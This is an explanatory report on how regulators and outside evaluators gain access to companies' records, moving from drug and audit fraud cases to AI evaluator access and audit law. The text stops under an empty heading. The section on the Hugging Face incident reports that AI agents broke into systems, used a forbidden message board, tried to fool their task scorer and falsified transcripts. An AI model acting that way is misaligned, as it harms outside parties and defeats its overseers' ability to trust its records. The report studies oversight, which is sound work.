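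Part of the fraud involved stability tests, which show whether a drug will keep its strength until its expiration date. A company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity, then tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted that a factory had carried out some stability tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. Some tests that should have been months apart were done on the same day or within a few days of each other. Samples had also sat for unknown periods in a refrigerator, where drugs usually deteriorate more slowly. The company paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

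Someone reading only the reports would have seen a series of passing results. To discover the fraud, an inspector would have needed to check when the laboratory's machines ran the samples, or to open the refrigerator. The FDA had the legal power to do both before Thakur wrote to it, but it had no reason to suspect these particular figures. Even with Thakur's help, the FDA took until September 2008 to block more than 30 of the company's drugs from two factories.

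In *Indian Labs Deleted Test Results for U.S. Drugs, Documents Show*, Edney and Gokhale (2014) reviewed FDA documents and found manipulation of quality tests similar to Ranbaxy's at dozens of other companies' plants in India.

### Do surprise visits find more?

Foreign plants have usually had weeks to prepare for an FDA inspection. In January 2014 the agency began a trial of surprise and short-notice visits in India, starting with a plant owned by Ranbaxy. According to Newsweek (2019), an FDA official who feared a leak booked flights outside the agency's normal travel system and moved the visit from Monday to Sunday. The inspectors found dozens of workers backdating documents, and a notebook on one desk listing the records the workers still had to fabricate.

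The journalist Katherine Eban tells this story in *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* (New York Times, 2019). By her analysis of FDA records, the share of inspections that received the agency's most serious classification rose by almost 60 percent during the trial. At another plant, the sterility test records were perfect, but most of the samples they described did not exist. The FDA ended the trial in July 2015 without explaining why.

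A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase came from surprise, because FDA inspectors were also getting better at finding fraud. One inspector, Peter Baker, had started skipping the guided tour and going straight to the laboratory's computers to look for test results the company had not reported. He found fraudulent or deceptive data at 29 of the 38 plants he inspected in India, and colleagues copied his methods.

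A newer pilot, which the FDA started in India and China in 2022, should give a clearer answer. The agency plans about 250 inspections with no more than 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, and had completed about 62 percent of them by March 2026. According to GAO, the FDA sends two investigators on the unannounced visits for safety, while most inspections used to have one. Unless the announced visits also have two, the second investigator could explain part of any difference in results.

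In May 2025, without waiting for the results, the FDA said it would make more surprise visits abroad. It noted that, across food, drugs and other products, it already found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones. In its drug inspections for fiscal 2025, however, the FDA gave its most serious classification to 21.6 percent of those in the United States, 17.9 percent in India and 8.0 percent in China. Chinese plants may be better run or better prepared for visits. The figures can't show which, and the FDA doesn't choose plants at random in any of the three countries.

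### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. It reported large profits from business supposedly handled by partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, and said a trustee managed bank accounts holding much of the money. Ernst & Young (EY) gave Wirecard's financial statements clean audit opinions for about a decade.

Auditors can check a company's cash simply by writing to its bank and having the bank reply to them directly. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY had failed to do this for three years with the Singapore bank that supposedly held money for Wirecard. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. A trustee's letter is weak evidence if the trustee is helping the company deceive its auditor, even though the letter comes from outside the company.

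The *Financial Times* had been publishing allegations about Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and in 2019 it drew on documents from a whistleblower in the company's Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares, and it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired KPMG to investigate. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the revenue from the partner companies was real, partly because it could not get the necessary records, a problem auditors call a scope limitation.

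By then, Wirecard claimed that €1.9 billion was in two banks in the Philippines. EY received confirmations that appeared to come from the banks, but in June 2020 the banks told EY that the documents were false. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on June 25.

EY said even a very thorough audit may not uncover a fraud in which several parties conspire. That is generally true, but it is a poor excuse for not writing to the bank. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients. The PCAOB had no role in these audits because Wirecard was not listed in the United States. An inspector who read EY's workpapers earlier could have noticed that the evidence for the cash came from the trustee, even without knowing it was forged.

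### Checking records against something else

Ranbaxy and Wirecard both produced plenty of records, but in each case the company, or someone working with it, had written the ones that mattered. Access to records is much more useful if inspectors or auditors can compare them with something the company does not control.

In finance, the bank's direct reply serves this purpose. A newer PCAOB standard, which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, makes the check harder to skip. Auditors must generally confirm cash with whoever holds it or get the information directly from another knowledgeable outside source, and they must control the process so that the client can't intercept the letter.

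For drugs, the closest equivalent is to test the product. The FDA has tested aerosol medicines for benzene, which can cause cancer, and other medicines for two toxic alcohols, but it mostly relies on the manufacturers' own tests. According to a news report on the website of the law firm Stein Mitchell, the agency ran its own studies only if it received enough complaints about a medicine. Testing also has limits, because a good tablet from one batch is weak evidence that the next batch is good.

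A company's own records can sometimes expose it too. Faking a printed test result is easy, but making it agree with the machine's log, the number of samples on the shelf and the hours the chemist was in the building is harder. Baker found so much fraud because he looked at files that companies had not thought to clean up. This kind of check becomes less reliable as companies learn which files inspectors open, which is one reason for inspectors to vary their searches and arrive unannounced.

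Employees are another source that a company can't fully control. Insiders raised the alarm at Ranbaxy and Wirecard, and at KPMG over the stolen inspection lists. Regulators still needed access to records afterward to establish whether the accusations were true.

An AI auditor could apply the same principle by rerunning some of a developer's safety tests instead of only reading the results, or by comparing its training logs with bills from an outside cloud provider. A developer that owns its data centers would have fewer outside bills to compare. Rerunning tests would also be of little use unless the auditor could establish that the company had supplied the model it actually used.

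## Have financial regulators ever inspected proprietary algorithms?

The closest precedent for compelled access to a valuable algorithm comes from futures trading. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed requiring firms that trade by computer to let its staff inspect their source code. Source code, the instructions that programmers write, contains these firms' trading strategies. The firms objected strongly, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. Bank regulators have reviewed banks' models since at least the 1990s with much less conflict, and they can answer many of their questions without reading code.

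### Why the CFTC wanted the code

In 2012, faulty trading software cost the stock-trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) warned that mistaken orders could quickly affect many other traders. It proposed limits on the size and frequency of orders, and systems for canceling them.

Each firm would also have had to keep a "source code repository" with copies of all the code in use and a record of each important change, including who made it, when and why. MarketVoice's *Automated trading CFTC pushes better risk controls* says that the CFTC could have read the code during ordinary examinations, without a subpoena. At the time, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015), the CFTC could obtain code in fewer situations, and firms often negotiated the terms.

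The regulator had a good argument, because market data show which orders a program sent but not why. A burst of canceled orders could come from a programming error or from an attempt to mislead other traders about demand. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the CFTC that nobody could reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

The CFTC also noted that firms under its supervision already had to open their other books and records to it, and that its staff handled trade secrets every day. It said some critics had misread the proposal, which did not require firms to send in their code regularly or store it with the government. The CFTC usually issues subpoenas when it is investigating a possible violation, but the staff who oversee markets might need to understand a sudden disruption even when they don't suspect a violation.

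### What the firms feared

Source code was the firms' most valuable intellectual property, according to LexBlog, and unlike ordinary business records. A rival who obtained it could copy a firm's trading strategy or trade against it. Firms worried that hackers would steal code from government computers, and some argued that the demand for source code was unconstitutional.

Commenters also raised practical objections. Some doubted that the CFTC had the staff to understand the code. Others said that code alone would not explain a trading problem, because a program's behavior also depends on its settings and on market conditions. At a public meeting in June 2016, several participants suggested looking at log files, which record what a program did and can help show what triggered its actions. Many firms also used software from outside suppliers that would not let the firms see the code.

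The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, opposed the repository but accepted a duty to preserve code and track changes so that the CFTC could obtain the material when appropriate.

### The 2016 revision

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) gave the firms part of what they wanted. Staff would no longer be able to demand code unless the commissioners approved a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for records as part of market oversight. Firms would have to keep their code, records of changes to it and log files for five years, but they would not have to create logs they didn't already produce. The CFTC estimated that a new trading-volume threshold would limit the rules to about 120 firms.

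Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo still voted against it. In his *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he pointed out that the CFTC could already get code with a subpoena. A firm that receives a subpoena can challenge its scope and timing or claim legal privilege. A special call would give the firm no such opportunity and would be no faster, since both needed a vote of the commissioners.

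This objection was serious because the Supreme Court had required neutral review a year earlier in *Patel*, the hotel case, and a vote by the agency that wants the records is not neutral.

Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Hackers had recently taken 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. A week before the vote, the OCC, the national bank regulator, had disclosed that an employee had downloaded thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and could not later find the drives. The CFTC had said it might read code at a firm's offices or on computers with no network connection, but the rule did not require it to do either. Giancarlo suggested writing such protections into the rule, which would have addressed much of his concern about security.

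Giancarlo also worried that foreign governments would copy the rule. The United States had opposed China's attempts to obtain American companies' source code, and would find it harder to keep opposing them while making a similar demand at home.

### The withdrawal and what replaced it

The CFTC first set a comment deadline of January 24, 2017, four days after a new president took office. Giancarlo became the agency's chairman that year. The rule never took effect, and in June 2020 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) specifically rejected making firms hand over code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the proposal "likely unconstitutional", according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*, but no court decided the question.

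In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three principles for futures exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles do not apply directly to trading firms, as SRZ's *CFTC Actions on Automated Trading* (2020) noted when they were proposed. Quintenz, who supported them, said they merely put existing practice into the rules.

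The CFTC can still subpoena source code, but the withdrawal also ended the plan to make firms preserve it, so a firm may have deleted the version that caused the trouble before a subpoena arrives. The hedge funds' association had been willing to accept the preservation requirement.

### How examiners review a bank's models

Banks use models to estimate things such as how likely a borrower is to default or how much the bank would lose if house prices fell. Bank regulators call their inspections "examinations", and federal law lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) look into all of a national bank's affairs, including its models. The OCC issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models as early as 1997.

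In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough influence to get it changed. They also asked for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, what it assumes and where it may fail, a test similar to the one for an auditor's workpapers.

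SR 11-7 is no longer in force. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the federal bank regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the same three parts of validation, the bank's own check on whether a model works:

| Part of validation | What the bank checks |
|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Whether the design, data and assumptions make sense for the model's purpose |
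| Outcomes analysis | Whether the model's predictions match what later happened |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change |

The new guidance is looser. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It puts less weight on keeping validators organizationally separate from developers. Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

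It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, which carry out tasks. The OCC addressed these in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework named after the government's new term for AI. The framework suggests basing controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that this framework, too, sets no enforceable requirements.

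State regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have similar material. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published a list of questions for examiners to ask and documents to request.

### Examining a credit model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide which car loans to approve. The examiner asks for the developers' description of the model, the validation report, the bank's response to any criticisms in that report, recent monitoring reports, and a comparison of predicted and actual defaults.

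The model predicted that 2 percent of borrowers in one range of scores would default within a year. The bank made 10,000 of these loans, so it expected 200 defaults, but 340 borrowers defaulted. If each borrower's default were independent of the others, chance would usually keep the total between about 172 and 228. Defaults are not really independent, because a recession can push many borrowers into trouble at once. The examiner therefore asks the bank to divide the loans by where customers applied:

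| Where customers applied | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 8,000 | 160 | 165 |
| Website | 2,000 | 40 | 175 |

A weak economy should have affected both groups, but the model worked well for branch customers and badly for people who applied online. The examiner can find the reason in the developers' description of the model, which they built from the records of branch customers before the bank started lending online. Without having read any code, the examiner can now ask whether the validators noticed this, and who decided to use the model for online customers anyway.

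The examiner may also want to know whether the software does what its description says. The bank can run applications whose correct scores are known, or its validators can build their own version of the model and compare the results. If the program mistakes monthly income for annual income, either test should reveal it. The bank must also give rejected applicants specific reasons, and changing one input at a time can help show whether those reasons match what lowered the score.

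Reading code is more useful for finding behavior that tests are unlikely to trigger, especially if someone has hidden it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognized the test and turned up the pollution controls. A bank usually wants its credit model to be accurate, since it loses money on bad loans. But a trader who uses a program to manipulate a market has a strong reason to disguise what it does. This partly explains why the CFTC wanted the code.

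If the bank bought the model, it may not have the code either. The 2026 guidance accepts this, but says a bank should still learn how a supplier's model works and compare the model's predictions with outcomes. Under the CFTC's 2016 proposal, a trading firm would have been responsible for producing its supplier's code even if the supplier refused to provide it.

### Who owns the examiner's findings?

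The examiner's report on the credit model, the bank's ratings, and the regulator's letters about problems are all confidential supervisory information. They belong to the regulator, even when the copies are in the bank's files. The bank may show them to its directors and employees who need them and, under certain conditions, to its outside lawyers and auditors. The bank generally may not show them to investors or other banks without permission.

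Documents a bank prepares for its own business, such as a model's manual, still belong to the bank after an examiner reads them. Federal law also exempts examination reports from public-records requests. A bank that gives its regulator a legally privileged document can still claim the privilege against anyone else. Banks can therefore be fairly open with examiners without helping people who might sue them.

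These rules do not stop hackers, as the theft of the OCC's email showed. The regulators have since said they will tell banks about breaches of their own systems within 72 hours. But Pape (2026) notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas a binding rule requires banks to report serious breaches to regulators within 36 hours.

Secrecy also keeps warnings from the public. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank changed a model's assumption in April 2022 about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. The model then showed less danger from rising interest rates, even though the bank had done nothing to reduce the danger. Examiners criticized the bank's interest-rate modeling in November 2022 but did not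 make the bank fix it in time, and depositors knew nothing about the criticism.

### Why did banks accept what trading firms refused?

Banks accept examination as a condition of their licenses and deposit insurance. Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months, and the OCC has long kept resident examiners working year-round at the largest banks. Resident examiners can ask follow-up questions the next day and read sensitive files without taking copies away. But they may grow too sympathetic to a bank they see every day, so regulators rotate them. Some people have proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies in a similar way.

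Some of the trading firms had no such relationship with the CFTC. They traded with their own money, did not hold customers' funds and had never had to register. The CFTC was proposing both to start supervising them and to claim access to their most valuable secret.

Bank examiners also ask for less, because they can begin with the bank's own validation of its model and look further if it seems weak. This takes less technical expertise and exposes fewer secrets. A leak would probably also hurt a bank less than a trading firm. A competitor who saw a bank's credit model would still have to find borrowers and fund the loans, while a trading strategy can stop working once others know about it.

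Politics also contributed to the rule's failure. A majority of the CFTC's commissioners supported the 2016 version and might have adopted it if the election had gone the other way. Its failure therefore does not prove that such a rule could never work.

Bank examiners can still read a bank's validation reports, but they may find it harder to make the bank act on what they learn. The OCC (2026) announced a joint rule in August 2026 on when examiners may formally require a bank to correct a problem, saying it wanted them to concentrate on the most significant risks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

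## What access do AI companies give outsiders now, and what do researchers propose?

Federal law lets bank examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs, but outsiders usually need an AI company's permission to see its records. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers also have a good deal of influence over what the outsiders assess, when they do it and what they publish.

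By late 2026, AI companies' access agreements with outsiders ranged from a few days of testing a model to months of work inside a company. Access had expanded considerably since 2025. But in the best-known cases, the company still chose the outsiders and could remove material from what they published.

### A few days with a new model

Outside evaluators have often tested a finished model shortly before its release, giving it questions and tasks to look for dangerous abilities such as carrying out a cyberattack. Many have only black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and see its answers but not its inner workings. Some companies also let them read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude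 Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

A week is short because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as a bug in the test or a refusal to do a task it could have done. Without time to repair the test and run it again, evaluators may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has.

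Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about the model, and time as separate matters, since a company could be generous with one and stingy with the others. Evaluation periods vary from nothing before release to more than 20 business days. For the other two, they propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
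| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The information could include details of the training data, the company's own test results and how its safeguards work. An evaluator with the internal results can see what the company failed to test. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code does not specify what evaluators should get.

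Deeper access can expose developers' confidential information. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an outsider work out its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably address most of these risks.

Testing only the finished model misses some of the danger, however good the access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, so a test just before release would have come too late. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it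 is trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the point about timing is right.

### Reading a company's own risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. According to METR, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees for a 2025 pilot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR received for a February 2026 report: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

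METR also read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the passages cut from the public version and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for cutting them, so readers could learn from an outsider whether the missing passages mattered.

A reviewer of an AI company's risk report starts with what the company says about itself, and depends much more than an FDA inspector does on which documents the company thinks are relevant. An inspector who doubts a test result can open the log of the machine that produced it. The reviewer can ask the company written questions, but these help only if the reviewer knows what to ask.

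### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine internal records of the incident. The investigators were two METR employees and a METR contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI first planned a two-day on-site visit. It then invited the team back twice, once to clear up questions about how it had compiled the data and to run more experiments, and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts after the team had pointed out gaps.

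OpenAI showed the team more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a message board they were not supposed to have. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. METR used these records to work out that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the automated scorer for their tasks worked so that they could fool it.

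Three people could not read all this in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the team at first mistook it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had organized much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the error might have reached the published report.

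Some of the records were false. The agents worked on the assumption that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them and found one that made a transcript show a different command from the one an agent had run. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR checked contained such fakes, all small in scale. Unlike at Ranbaxy, the drug maker where people invented test results, the software under investigation falsified these records itself, without anyone at the company asking it to.

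OpenAI also decided which dates the team could investigate. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry and its planned fixes. The team could therefore learn a lot about what the agents did, but much less about why OpenAI had ended up with agents that would do it. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to the news site The Decoder.

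METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

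METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR says this affected its judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its findings. PCAOB inspectors don't face this pressure, because an accounting firm that dislikes an inspection report can't decline the next inspection.

### Evaluators inside the company

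On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each company building the most advanced models give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed.

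Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its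 employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

The publication terms are more precise than those in the September essay. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. By comparison, the FDA itself decides what to redact from an inspection report, and the company at most gives its opinion.

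Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

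In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. For now, a company that has agreed to let evaluators in can presumably decline to renew the agreement.

### What Anthropic cut from METR's November report

On November 5, METR published its most ambitious assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent just over 11 weeks at the company, until October 29, working the hours of two or three full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though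 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

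This isn't a scope limitation, because METR saw the evidence even though its readers didn't. Investors are in much the same position with a financial audit, since they read a short opinion and never see the workpapers. But they have some reason to trust the opinion because PCAOB inspectors can read the workpapers later, while no comparable body can read METR's.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information because they were too commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding them makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off". The FDA, by contrast, can show a confidential record to Congress without making it public.

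For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The rule it announced in October allows redactions only in narrower categories, and it isn't clear whether those would have covered the material removed here. Facts about model design would qualify, but figures on how much AI speeds up the company's research might not.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was based on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An unwelcome finding reached the public in this case, but that is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a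 more damaging one.

### Can a colleague be an auditor?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks Amodei's plan is naive. He told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, whatever the technical justification. The November report supports some of their concern. Anthropic gave its competitors as the reason for the cuts, and nobody outside the two organizations can check whether each cut served that purpose.

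The difficulty gets worse when the methods are new. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Readers of a financial audit can take the evidence on trust because accountants largely agree on how to count cash. Experts need to see the evidence if they could reasonably draw different conclusions from it.

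Chiodo and Edwards also object to seating evaluators among the staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bank regulators rotate their resident examiners for this reason. Anthropic could ask for a similar rotation, but few people outside AI companies have the skills to do the evaluators' work.

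Still, Chiodo gives a good reason for auditors to work on site. He says they primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. An evaluator who never meets the staff may stay impartial but learn very little. The investigation at OpenAI supports Chiodo's view, since the team needed the company's help to understand how the data had been put together.

Working inside a company could also distort an evaluator's tests. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. If an embedded evaluator appears to be an employee, the model may behave better than it does with the public.

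Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture, and it is paying Accenture. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company has said that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no fee, which removes the most obvious pressure, but it still needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every developer of the most advanced models engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. That would be stricter than both Anthropic's current practice and financial auditing, where the client chooses its accounting firm.

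### How much confidence should an audit give?

An evaluator can have excellent access and still reach an unreliable conclusion, for example if the company has lied about which model it uses. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for developers of advanced models generally. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even less on trust. At AAL-4, the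 auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. Ernst & Young could not have reached AAL-4 at Wirecard just by reading everything the company gave it, because some of the documents were forged. The depth of METR's access during its 11 weeks at Anthropic looks more like AAL-2, but METR studied one question, not the whole company.

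The higher levels require more access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. Brundage and colleagues would protect the most sensitive material by showing it only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarize or analyze files too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary. METR's trouble with unreliable AI analysts suggests that this would work best where the auditor could check a sample of the originals.

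Charnock and colleagues list more ordinary precautions used in other industries. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, log which files they open, and have them read documents in a supervised room. They can also limit each evaluator to the information the job requires, but that conflicts with the main advantage of employee-like access, because the evaluator is then unlikely to come across a message thread about a problem nobody had thought to investigate.

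Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the conditions they depend on change, since an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full text. A regulator with METR's unredacted November report could judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the redactions were necessary, but under a voluntary agreement, the company decides whether any regulator receives it.

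## What do the new AI audit laws compel, and what do they leave out?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and give it access to their records. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), no state had previously required annual outside audits of the most advanced models. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further, and would probably stop Illinois from enforcing its own audits. The European Union gives comparable powers to officials instead of private auditors.

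### Who needs an auditor in Illinois

The Illinois Act applies to a company that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The company must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risks, what it does about those risks, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon.

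The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to do more than compare the framework with what staff did. If a developer reports that a new model gave no useful help with making a virus, the auditor may need to read the tests behind that claim. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak one could pass.

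As in financial auditing, the company picks and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor must get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. That should cover test results, approval emails and incident reports. The Illinois General Assembly did not mention staff or computer systems, so an uncooperative developer could hand over documents and refuse interviews. Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, would consider such an audit nearly worthless.

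### An auditor who may not take notes

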